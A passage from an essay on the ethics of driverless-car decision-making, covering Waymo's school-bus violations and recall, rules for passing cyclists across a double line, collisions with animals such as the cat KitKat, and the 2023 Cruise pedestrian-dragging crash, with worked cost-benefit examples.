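In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) included pedestrians and cyclists. They trained a planner by trial and error on recorded traffic to make as much progress as possible while keeping the expected total of an "ethical risk" below a fixed limit. This risk combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm, for everyone involved. Li and Okhrin report that the planner reduced this risk compared with other planners while driving well. However, the software predicted pedestrians' movements by adding random error to the paths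 they actually took later, which a real car could not know.

In Tolksdorf and colleagues' simulation, the other road users also kept to their paths whatever the car did. Any difference between two runs must therefore come from the planner, so the simulation can show how a given choice divides risk among people who don't react to the car. But it may exaggerate the danger of a bold manoeuvre, since real drivers and pedestrians would often brake or step back.

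The simulation can't show what happens once people learn how the car behaves. If a fleet switched to the collective setting and yielded more often, pedestrians might step out more often and with less room to spare, which would undo some of the gain in safety. Or they might wait more calmly, trusting the car to stop, and take fewer chances with small gaps. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to simulate pedestrians who grow impatient, turn back and remember what the last car did, and then observe the same streets before and after a real fleet changed its settings.

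## School buses, solid lines and decisions left to rules

If engineers and companies are badly placed to weigh a pedestrian's risk against a passenger's delay, perhaps the car should just obey traffic law instead. Legislatures would then make the moral judgements in public, and the software would only apply them.

School buses are the strongest case for this proposal. All 50 US states require vehicles to stop for a stopped school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus) extended, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). A driver does not have to estimate how likely a child is to run into the road, or decide how much a minute's delay matters. Even so, Waymo's cars broke the rule at least 30 times in Atlanta and Austin between May 2025 and January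 2026.

### Waymo's record with school buses

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened the agency's investigation on 17 October 2025, after media reports of an incident in Atlanta. In a later letter to Waymo, NHTSA said the car came out of a side street to the right of the bus, crossed in front of it and turned left around it, passing close to students getting off and then passing the stop arm on the other side. Atlanta's schools reported six cases between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The videos also show a Waymo car crossing a double yellow line at least three times.

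By 20 November, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the district's lawyer, who wrote that in one of them the car drove past the bus "while the student was still in the road". Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all. A driver can leave a stop sign once the way is clear, but has to stay stopped for a school bus.

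Waymo explained this in a recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public and school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With that software, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

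Both instructions were sensible. Perhaps nobody at Waymo decided that a bus's progress mattered more than a child's safety, but the software behaved as if it did whenever its predictions made the two instructions conflict. Another aim could override staying stopped, so in practice it was not a fixed rule. Waymo changed the software so that a car no longer puts clearing the way above staying stopped for the bus, and installed the new version in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

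This fault can't explain every case in which a car passed a bus. Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, but Atlanta's count begins in May. Waymo also links only 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the violations Austin alone had documented.

#### After the fix

Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought Austin's total to 24. In the 19 December video, an adult and a child cross in front of a Waymo car that slows but doesn't fully stop, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026). Early in December, the district had lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test. Waymo said it used the session to collect data on light patterns and conditions,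 which suggests its software had trouble recognising the signals as well as deciding which instructions took priority.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports that the NTSB added an incident of 25 March to its own investigation, which it had begun in January. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy works. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, by which time every affected car had the new software. In the published counts for Atlanta and Austin, however, most violations took place before that date, so the agency must know of many later incidents that those counts leave out.

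Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations may reflect a real repair, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and has not yet produced a finding.

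Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally. Austin's bus cameras record a little over 7,000 violations a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the district began using them to issue citations. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, conceded that Waymo's 24 looked small by comparison. But he complained that Waymo kept receiving citations, whereas about 98% of the people cited in the first semester did not receive a second. The comparison is a little unfair, since a fleet meets far more school buses than one commuter does. Still, all the cars run the same software, so one correction should reach the whole fleet within days. To compare Waymo with human drivers fairly, the district would need to know how often each meets a stopped bus.

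#### Whether to keep the cars running

On 20 November the district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later the director of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend service. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its software fixes were sufficient. According to Education Week (2026), Atlanta's schools made a similar request.

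In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend service when it has proof that its cars are breaking a road rule. The school-bus law does not provide any. Waymo points out that nobody had been hurt, that its cars' sensors could still detect children while passing a bus, and that its cars have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. A suspension might even have increased the danger if people who could not get a Waymo rode with human drivers instead.

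But the district had asked for a pause of about eight hours on school days, not a withdrawal from the city, and Koopman notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars. The company weighed its overall safety record against a specific known fault and decided in its own favour. It may have been right about the total risk, but it was still making a value judgement that a good average excuses a repeated violation. Following rules was supposed to prevent the company from making that kind of judgement.

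### The bus on East Oltorf Street

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video, describes one of the later violations, in which the car at first did what the law requires.

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street has two lanes each way, a turning lane and no central divider. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

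Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the assistant answered, a fourth vehicle went by in the lane to the right of the Waymo car. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

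The NTSB has not determined a probable cause or explained why the assistant answered "No". The assistant may have had a poor picture, misread a clear one or misunderstood the question, which had two parts. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

The Texas legislature wrote the rule but had no part in applying it. Someone has to judge whether a vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and here several people shared that judgement. Engineers had decided how uncertain the software must be before it asks for help, someone had worded the question, and the remote assistant answered it. Waymo had also designed the system so that one person's "No" could send a stationary car past a bus.

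The other drivers may have influenced the outcome too. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing vehicles prompted the question, whereas the NTSB gives only the order of events. If The Star is right, the software treated other people's driving as a reason to doubt that the rule applied. That is often sensible, since traffic passing a school bus may mean that its signals are off, but such traffic is weak evidence in a city with 7,000 recorded violations a year.

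The two possible mistakes also differed greatly in seriousness. A wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting, along with whoever was behind it. If one person was held up for 30 seconds, the delay would have cost about 11 cents by the official American values used earlier. Waiting was then worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a child's death by more than about one in 85 million. A designer who took this difference seriously would not let the car go on a single "No". The software could require a second assistant to agree, or keep the car still until its own cameras showed that the arms had folded back.

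People often propose keeping a human in the loop to correct a machine's poor judgement. In this case the software correctly stopped the car, but the car started moving again because of a human's answer. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how companies use remote assistants.

### A cyclist and a solid double line

Hardly anyone thinks a driver should pass a school bus to save a minute. People are less committed to other traffic rules. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts on automated driving about one of those rules.

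The experts watched a video in which an automated car takes a passenger to an important meeting. The road has a solid double yellow line, which drivers in either direction may not cross. A cyclist ahead is travelling at half the car's speed. No safe passing zone is in view, but the opposite lane is empty. The car can stay behind the cyclist and make its passenger late, or cross the line and overtake.

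Before showing the video, the researchers had asked what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. They sorted the answers into thirteen categories of reasons. Some are familiar from earlier cases, such as safety, obeying the law, fairness, efficiency and comfort. Others include local driving customs, emissions and whether other people see the car's behaviour as courteous. (The study starts from the idea of meaningful human control, on which a machine should respond to human reasons; a later section takes it up.)

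When the experts predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist, they mostly cited the law and safety. Only one expert, the group's only specialist in the legal aspects of automated vehicles, said that it should stay there. The paper cites six others who favoured overtaking. They argued that a car crawling behind a cyclist holds up traffic, makes the cyclist nervous and frustrates everyone, and that drivers behind may then do something dangerous.

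Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from these answers. Safety always comes first. When strict obedience to the law conflicts with comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should do the practical thing if safety is fully maintained. The car should obey the law by default and depart from it only in carefully limited ways, when a more important value requires it.

#### How much weight the study can bear

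The study provides a useful list of reasons but only weak evidence about which should take priority. The researchers recruited the 18 experts, 12 of them academics, through their own contacts and then by referral. The paper refers to seven countries, but its list of participants includes only four: the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. A wider group that included regulators and insurers might have treated the law as less flexible.

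In the questions about the video, interviewers asked the experts what would happen and why, so those who said what *should* happen were volunteering an opinion. The interviewers also asked ranking questions, but the researchers left those answers for later work. "Safety first" is therefore the researchers' interpretation of what people said, not the result of a vote. Several experts also expected the passenger to take the wheel and overtake, which nobody can do in a driverless car.

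A larger problem is that experts cited safety for both choices. One said that following the cyclist would avoid a risky manoeuvre, while another wanted the car to overtake because holding up traffic is risky. A car also cannot overtake with safety "fully maintained" if that means adding no risk. Suppose the car would otherwise travel at 30 mph and the cyclist is riding at 15 mph. To get from 10 metres behind the bicycle to 10 metres in front of it, the car needs nearly four seconds and about 52 metres of road. An oncoming car at 30 mph covers another 52 metres in that time. The opposite lane therefore has to be clear for more than 100 metres, so 80 metres of empty lane before a bend is not enough.

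If the car stays behind the cyclist for a mile, its passenger loses two minutes, worth about 44 cents by the official values. Overtaking is justified only if it raises the chance of a death by less than about one in 21 million. This calculation leaves out injuries, delays to the drivers behind and the cyclist's stress. The added risk may well be that small on a long straight road, but road authorities tend to paint solid lines where it is larger.

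### Three ways to program the double line

An engineer could put the rule about the double line into the software in at least three ways.

With a fixed rule, the car never crosses the line. With a heavily weighted rule, crossing carries a large penalty that enough delay can outweigh. For example, the penalty might equal 300 seconds of one person's time, with the planner adding up the delay to everyone it can see. A rule with listed exceptions forbids crossing except in circumstances specified in advance. One of Suryana and colleagues' experts said that British law works this way and lets drivers cross to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph.

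The table applies each version to a car that would otherwise travel at 30 mph. Every vehicle carries one person, and the opposite lane is visibly clear for long enough. All the numbers except the 10 mph limit are invented for illustration.

| Cyclist ahead | Total delay | Fixed rule | Weighted rule | Rule with an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph for a mile, nobody behind | 120 s | stays behind | stays behind | stays behind |
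| 15 mph for a mile, two cars behind | 360 s | stays behind | crosses | stays behind |
| 8 mph for a mile, nobody behind | 330 s | stays behind | crosses | crosses |
| 8 mph for half a mile, nobody behind | 165 s | stays behind | stays behind | crosses |

A fixed rule is the easiest to check but also the most likely to produce absurd results. If a cyclist stops in the lane to mend a chain, a car that may never cross a solid line has to wait behind her until she has finished.

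The weighted rule never leaves the car stuck permanently, but nobody on the road can predict when it will cross the line. An oncoming driver would have to know how many cars were queuing behind it. If a planner treated a school bus the same way, a long enough queue would justify driving past the children, however high the engineers had set the weight. They could raise the weight until no realistic queue could exceed it, but the rule would then be fixed in practice.

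Listed exceptions keep most of the predictability and prevent some absurd results. Their cutoffs are awkward, since a cyclist at 9 mph and one at 11 mph pose nearly the same problem, and the software has to measure the difference. The list will also miss some cases. The British exception, as the expert described it, covers slow cyclists but not a person pushing a broken-down scooter. Still, anyone can read the list, see what is missing and ask for an addition.

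For the school bus, a fixed rule is clearly the best of the three. The wait is usually short, and the bus may be hiding the children who are in danger, so the car's own estimate of the risk is least reliable when the risk is greatest. The cyclist, by contrast, is in plain view and may stay ahead for miles, so exceptions to the solid-line rule are worth having as long as the car can see far enough along the opposite lane.

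### What rules can and cannot settle

Rules make a car predictable to people who know nothing about its software. Several experts in Suryana and colleagues' study gave this as a reason for cars to obey the law, saying that other road users hesitate less when they can tell what a car will do. One thought a car should stop at a red light even with no hazard in sight, out of respect for shared norms.

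Rules also make it possible to hold a company to account. Austin's schools could count Waymo's violations, date them and send citations because passing a bus with its stop arm out is either legal or not. In Santa Monica, NHTSA has the much harder task of deciding whether a car that hit a child at a school "exercised appropriate caution". If Waymo's cars had been allowed to decide by weighing the risk at each bus, the company could have defended every pass as a reasonable judgment.

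A third argument is that the public should have a say in the rules cars follow. Voters can remove the legislators who pass a traffic law, and parents can speak at the hearing, but they can do neither when a company secretly decides how much weight its software gives a rule. An engineer who lets the car cross a solid line whenever the delay is long enough has in effect changed the law for a whole fleet, while a person who crosses it once has broken the law and risks a fine. The experts' case for flexibility relies on what a sensible driver would do, which makes this difference easy to miss.

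The reply to all three arguments is that traffic rules were never complete instructions, and some of them conflict. If an ambulance comes up behind a car that has stopped for a school bus, the car has a duty to clear the way and a duty to stay stopped, and somebody has to decide which comes first. Waymo's remedy puts staying stopped first, and its filing mentions no exception for emergencies.

No traffic law specifies a safe speed for passing a parked van that may hide a child, or what to do about a woman at the kerb who may or may not cross. A car that only followed the rules would have no instructions for most of the decisions in the earlier sections.

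Legislatures also wrote the rules for people, and expected drivers and police to use judgment in applying them. One expert argued that a car should match the speed of surrounding traffic, even above the posted limit, when keeping to the limit would be more dangerous. The expert also wanted cars to obey the law at roundabouts where human drivers routinely ignore it. These views are compatible, but applying both requires distinguishing harmless customs from dangerous ones. Tesla had to recall a feature that let its cars roll slowly through stop signs, as many people do.

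These replies show that a car cannot manage on rules alone, but not that its maker may choose which rules to break. If a rule works badly, as the double line sometimes does behind a slow cyclist, the company can publish its evidence and ask the legislature or regulator for an exception. Until it gets one, the car stays behind the bicycle and the passenger arrives two minutes late. Such delays matter, and could continue for years with 50 state legislatures to persuade, but they are small. Completely blocked roads need a quicker solution, and a regulator could issue a short list of temporary exceptions for them.

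Legislatures could also say what a car must do when it is unsure whether a rule applies. For school buses, the law might require the car to stay stopped until the stop arm folds back or a police officer waves it on. A car that mistook a parked yellow lorry for a school bus would then block the lane until someone corrected it, so the law would also have to specify who may correct the car and what they must see first.

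## Cats, dogs and deer in the road

Traffic law specifies what a driverless car must do at a stopped school bus, but it has almost no rules about cats in the road, so the car's programmers have to decide which animals it will brake for and how hard.

### The death of KitKat

At about 11:40 pm on 27 October 2025, a Waymo car was waiting for passengers outside Randa's Market on 16th Street in San Francisco. KitKat, a tabby who had lived at the shop for six years, walked off the pavement and sat down in front of the car. Meg Brigman, who had petted him earlier that evening, crouched by the front of the car and tried to coax him out. He moved further underneath, and she stepped back. The car then pulled away, and a rear wheel ran over him. He died soon afterwards.

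Three days later Waymo said that a cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away", and promised a donation to a local animal rights organisation, according to the neighbourhood news site Mission Local (2025). In December the shop's owner, Mike Zeidan, released security footage. Mission Local reports that it shows KitKat under the vehicle, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before the car drove off.

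Waymo had known more than its statement suggested. A spokeswoman, Katherine Barna, said the company had watched the car's footage shortly after the death, according to The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025), and her description matched the shop's video. Waymo's November crash report to the federal regulator, NHTSA's *Report 30270-12070* (2025), describes the cat sitting partly under the car while passengers boarded, and a pedestrian who seemed to be reaching for the cat. Waymo later explained that it had left Brigman out of its statement so as not to suggest she was to blame. That explanation doesn't account for the word "darted". KitKat did move just before the car left, but anyone reading the statement would have thought the car had no time to react.

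Waymo's cars have no sensors underneath, and Barna pointed out that human drivers can't see the road beneath them either. The space under the car is hidden, like the space behind a parked van, but KitKat had been sitting in the open before he went there. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that a human driver would probably have seen him go under and understood that he was still there, whereas automated vehicles "don't have a memory". That is too strong as a general claim, since driving software commonly keeps track of where objects have been. But nothing Waymo has made public shows whether its software failed to detect KitKat, lost track of him once he was out of view, or kept track of him but gave him too little weight, and each fault would need a different repair.

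Brigman's behaviour could also have alerted the car to a problem. She believes a human driver would have stopped to ask what was wrong. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies automotive technology, told The New York Times that Waymo's cars are good at predicting what passers-by will physically do, but that this one probably couldn't work out that a woman peering under it might signal a problem. According to Barna, the car left once Brigman was out of its path, so it treated her only as an obstacle.

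Zeidan asked for sensors under the cars. Brigman, who describes herself as a big supporter of Waymo, wanted the sensors too, along with a way for people outside a car to communicate with it. The official method was to scan a code on the car that led to a web page with contact details. Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, urged California to let counties vote on whether robotaxis may operate, according to KQED (2025), because companies currently need permits only from the state.

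Even someone who cares little about cats could think that the car should have waited. Keeping two passengers at the kerb for another 30 seconds costs about 22 cents by the official American values used earlier. If there was a one-in-ten chance that KitKat was still in the path of a wheel, waiting was worthwhile as long as his life was worth more than about $2.20. Zeidan also pointed out that a child could have been in front of the car. A toddler who crawled under the bumper would disappear from the sensors in the same way, so the case for fixing this fault doesn't depend on any view about animals.

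### Other collisions, and what makers have disclosed

Moving cars pose a harder problem. Changing Lanes' *The Death of KitKat* reports that a Waymo car killed a small dog in San Francisco in May 2023, in a collision the company called "unavoidable", and that a car from Cruise, then a rival, injured a Labrador six weeks later. Another Waymo car hit a small unleashed dog on 30 November 2025, a month after KitKat's death, and the dog's family had it put down. Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026), a repost of a Daily Mail article, counts at least nine animal crashes that Waymo reported to NHTSA between July 2025 and July 2026, six of them with domestic animals.

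These reports give some idea of how the cars respond to animals. When a dog came out between two parked cars in San Francisco in June 2026, a Waymo car slowed and moved left before the dog ran into its front corner, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-15403* (2026). NHTSA's *Report 30270-13663* (2026) describes a car with a test driver aboard that slowed for a raccoon on a Texas highway in January 2026 and hit it. NHTSA's *Report 30270-13270* (2025), which seems to cover the dog hit on 30 November, gives a speed of 20 mph and doesn't mention slowing.

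Waymo's cars slow down at least sometimes for animals as small as a raccoon. The reports don't include how hard the cars braked or how far away they detected the animal. They also omit every animal the cars avoided, and probably many small ones that were hit but left no mark. The New York Times notes that human drivers kill hundreds of animals a year in San Francisco, but nobody can tell whether humans or driverless cars kill more per mile without knowing how many miles each drove.

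Some of these collisions involve the same problem as the parked van. In September 2025, a Waymo car on a narrow street in Austin hit a domestic animal that had emerged from behind a parked vehicle. NHTSA's *Report 30270-11840* (2025) gives the car's speed as 26 mph. If the car had slowed down in case parked vehicles hid a child, it would also have had a better chance of missing the animal.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" in October 2026. Earlier that month he had said that the main problem Tesla was trying to solve at night was how to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Potter explains in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that Tesla relies on cameras, which need contrast to pick out an animal, and that its robotaxi service in Austin closes at 11 pm. It is hard to accept without evidence that Tesla is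 giving up a night's fares only to protect pets. Musk says that Tesla has solved the problem but has given no data, and NHTSA is investigating 3.2 million Teslas over crashes in poor visibility. A camera system that misses a kitten on dark tarmac may also miss a person in dark clothes who has fallen in the road.

In 2016 Volvo introduced a driver-assistance system in its ordinary cars that detects large animals such as elk, deer and horses and brakes for them. A year later the company told the Australian broadcaster ABC that kangaroos confused the system, because it judged how far away an animal was by where it touched the ground, and a kangaroo in mid-hop looked further away than it was.

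### How a size setting decides which animals count

Driving software has to ignore some small objects, or the car would brake for leaves, plastic bags and puffs of exhaust. Engineers can require a minimum number of sensor readings before the software treats something as an object. They can also let the car drive over objects below a set height, or limit how hard it brakes for each class of object.

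The table assumes a lidar that scans the road in horizontal rows 0.1 degrees apart, and software that reacts to an object only when at least five rows fall on it. Both numbers are invented, and real systems combine several sensors. At a distance of R metres, the rows are about 0.00175·R metres apart, so five rows fall on an object h metres tall once R is less than roughly h/0.0087. The last column uses the reaction time and braking that Graubohm and colleagues assumed for the parked van.

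| In the road | Height | Distance at which the software reacts | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 1.1 m | 126 m | 77 mph |
| Cat | 0.25 m | 29 m | 31 mph |
| Hedgehog | 0.12 m | 14 m | 19 mph |

At 30 mph, this car can only just stop in time for the cat and can't stop in time for the hedgehog. If the engineers required ten rows to reduce false alarms, the distances would halve and the car could no longer stop in time for the cat either, though the child would still be visible from 63 metres.

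A limit on braking has a similar effect. Suppose the car may brake at 6.5 metres per second squared for a person but only at 3 for a small animal. Braking from 30 mph, it would reach the cat at about 21 mph. The engineer who set the lower limit may have been thinking only about passenger comfort and rear-end collisions, but it still limits how much the car will do to save a cat.

Training data can also exclude animals, though less visibly. A network trained on thousands of pictures of dogs and only a few of hedgehogs will recognise dogs sooner and with more confidence, even though nobody chose to favour dogs.

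### Braking for a cat with someone behind

The braking threshold worked out for the Tempe crash compared a missed danger with a needless stop. With a cat in the road, the danger is real and the question is how much it matters. Let A be the worth of the cat's life in money, and s the amount by which hard braking raises its chance of survival. Let q be the chance that hard braking seriously injures someone behind, and I the cost of that injury. Leaving out delay and damage to the vehicles, the car should brake hard when

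s·A > q·I, or A > q·I/s.

The 2015 American guidance values a life at $9.4 million and a serious injury at 10.5% of that, or $987,000. We assume that hard braking raises the cat's chance of survival by half. The chances of injury in the table are invented, but their order is realistic.

| Behind the car | Chance of a serious injury | Hard braking is right if the cat's life is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
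| Nobody nearby | 1 in 1,000,000 | $2 |
| A car at a normal distance | 1 in 100,000 | $20 |
| A car very close | 1 in 10,000 | $200 |
| A motorcycle very close | 1 in 1,000 | $2,000 |

The answer varies a thousandfold depending on traffic. Someone who thinks of a cat as a $100 possession should want the car to brake hard only in the first two cases, while someone who would pay a $3,000 vet's bill to save the cat should want hard braking in all four.

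If a fleet of driverless cars met 10,000 cats a year with another car close behind, braking hard every time would save 5,000 cats and seriously injure one person. With a motorcycle close behind instead, the same policy would injure ten people. I suspect many readers who accept the first trade-off would hesitate over the second.

The formula also shows that some valuations that sound modest are not. Valuing a cat's life at 1% of a human life puts it at $94,000. At that value, the car should brake hard even if the chance of seriously injuring the motorcyclist is as high as one in 21, which few people would accept. If the cat's life counted as much as a person's, the car should brake even if doing so was certain to injure someone seriously.

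A driverless car has sensors facing backwards, so it can judge better than most human drivers how hard to brake for an animal. It can brake hard for a cat when the road behind is clear, and only gently when a motorcycle is close behind. It should also consider its passengers, because an emergency stop at speed can throw an unbelted passenger forward. Those who had just boarded the car that killed KitKat had not yet fastened their seat belts.

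Waymo reports 44 front-to-rear crashes with an injury, compared with the 76 it would expect from human drivers over the same distance, but the total doesn't show how many followed braking for an animal. In December 2025, a Waymo car entering a San Francisco junction detected that it had struck a bird in flight and stopped, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-13486*. It and the car behind then collided, which damaged property but caused no reported injuries. A car that has hit something usually has good reason to stop, since it might have hit a person, but a car sure that it has hit a bird could pull over beyond the junction.

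### Deer and cattle

The decision to stop is different for large animals because hitting one can hurt the people in the car. Collisions with animals kill around 200 people a year in the United States, mostly in crashes with deer. Cows and elk are even more dangerous because their legs are long enough for the bonnet to pass under the body, which can then come through the windscreen.

Suppose that hitting a deer seriously injures someone in the car once in every 200 collisions, and that hard braking halves that chance. Braking hard then prevents a serious injury once in every 400 times, which outweighs even the one-in-1,000 risk to the motorcyclist in the table. The car should therefore brake hard, even if we place no value on the deer's life.

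A planner that counted only human injuries would brake hard for deer and cattle but not for cats. It would protect animals according to how dangerous they are to hit, regardless of how much they can suffer. Treating all animals as a single class would be just as bad, because the car would brake either too readily for a squirrel or too late for a cow.

At highway speed, even a small animal can disable a car in live traffic, which puts the people in it at risk. The car that hit the raccoon in Texas was travelling at 49 mph and had to be towed. A Waymo car in Burlingame, California, also had to be towed after a deer ran into its path in May 2026. NHTSA's *Report 30270-15249* (2026) gives the Waymo's speed as 48 mph. The passenger, who wasn't wearing a seat belt, had no reported injury.

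Steering round an animal can be worse than hitting it, because the car may hit oncoming traffic or a tree instead. Road-safety advice for human drivers is generally to brake firmly for a deer and stay in the lane. A driverless car could also slow down before any animal appears, for example on wooded roads at dusk.

### How much an animal's life should count

On one view, animals on the road matter only as property or as hazards. British law comes close to this in the Road Traffic Act 1988, which requires a driver to stop after a collision that injures a horse, cow, ass, mule, sheep, pig, goat or dog, but not a cat, deer or fox. Most of the listed animals are livestock or working animals, so the list makes more sense as a way to help owners claim for a loss than as a ranking of which animals suffer. New York's equivalent law includes cats. Neither law requires anyone to brake before a collision.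 Both also depend on the driver noticing the collision, which a driverless car can do only if its makers have designed it to recognise a small bump as an animal.

The property view gives engineers a figure to work with, such as a market price or a vet's bill. But it gives a stray cat no value, although a stray feels a crushed pelvis as much as KitKat would have. It also fits badly with the laws in many countries that punish people for torturing animals they own, since an owner could treat an animal as he liked if it were only property.

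Most people probably hold a second view, that an animal's suffering matters in itself but less than a human's. Germany's 2017 ethics rules for automated driving, which a later section covers, are compatible with this view. When a dangerous situation can't be avoided, they require cars to accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. A car must therefore hit a dog rather than a cyclist, but the rules don't settle how likely an injury must be before this requirement applies. Every hard stop carries some chance of hurting someone, so on a strict reading a car could never brake hard for a cat, even with nobody in sight behind. It seems more sensible to apply the requirement only when the risk to people is appreciable, but someone would still have to define "appreciable". The requirement doesn't apply to KitKat's case, because nobody would have been hurt if the car had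 waited.

The philosopher Peter Singer has argued since the 1970s for a third view, that similar interests deserve equal weight whatever the species. Singer and Yip Fai Tse (2022), in *AI ethics: the case for including animals*, apply this concern for animals to AI, with driverless cars among their examples. Weighing interests equally does not make a cat's life equal to a person's, because Singer thinks a being with plans for its future usually loses more by dying. On his view, a car may put the motorcyclist's life first, but it must not discount the cat's pain merely because a cat feels it, or cause that pain to save a passenger a few seconds.

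Singer's view is hard to apply when many animals are on the road. If frogs can suffer, a car on a wet spring night might have to stop every few metres. It is also far less certain how much a frog suffers than how much a dog does. Someone who accepts Singer's principle could reply that such roads should close during the frogs' migration, as some already do, or that routing software should send cars another way.

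Oliver Bendel, who works on machine ethics in Switzerland, has tried to build concern for animals into the design of machines. In *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines* (2016), he proposes that designers draw a machine's choices as a tree of questions and write the moral reason beside each branch. His team also built a prototype robot vacuum cleaner that stops for ladybirds. For a car, the questions might be what kind of animal is ahead, whether it endangers the passengers and who is behind. A tree is much cruder than a planner that weighs risks, but outsiders could read it and object to omissions, such as a tree that doesn't cover cats.

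In practice, all of these views favour braking for a pet when the road behind is clear, since even the property view gives KitKat some worth. They disagree about strays and wild animals, and about how much risk a person should bear for an animal's sake.

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reports that the preference for sparing humans over pets was one of the three strongest in the online survey described earlier, though it was weaker in a group of countries that included much of Latin America. But the survey's cases involve certain deaths, so the answers don't show whether people think a car should brake for a dog when braking creates a one-in-10,000 risk to the driver behind or makes the car's passenger wait 30 seconds. The respondents were also self-selected, and many were young, college-educated men.

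Even a survey with a perfect sample and the right question would show only what people prefer. Human drivers' racial bias at crossings also reflects a preference, and nobody should program a car to copy it. A preference needs a reason to support it, and the obvious one here is that humans usually have more to lose by dying. That reason supports putting a person's life before a cat's, but not putting a person's convenience first. The animals with the most at stake also could not take part in the survey. Regulators can learn from surveys which rules people will put up with, which matters if the rules are to last, but they still have to judge whether the public is right.

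## Crash scenes and places where someone was recently killed

KitKat died because a car drove off when it should have waited. Two years earlier, a Cruise car had also driven off when it should have waited, with a woman underneath it. But stopped cars have delayed an ambulance and blocked fire crews, so the obvious remedy of keeping a car still whenever it is unclear whether it should move has its own risks.

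### The Cruise collision

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a woman started walking across 5th Street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the lane of an empty driverless Cruise car, then stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her. A Nissan with a human driver hit her, threw her in front of the Cruise car and left the scene.

Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told regulators, and the engineering consultants Exponent examined what the car did. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the two reports' timelines, and the table gives the main events.

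| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Its speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman steps onto the crossing |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the car's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the car's lane |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The car hits her, then runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
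| 1.83 | rising to 7.7 | The car sets off again, dragging her about 20 feet |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good |

The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing in front of it, because its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing.

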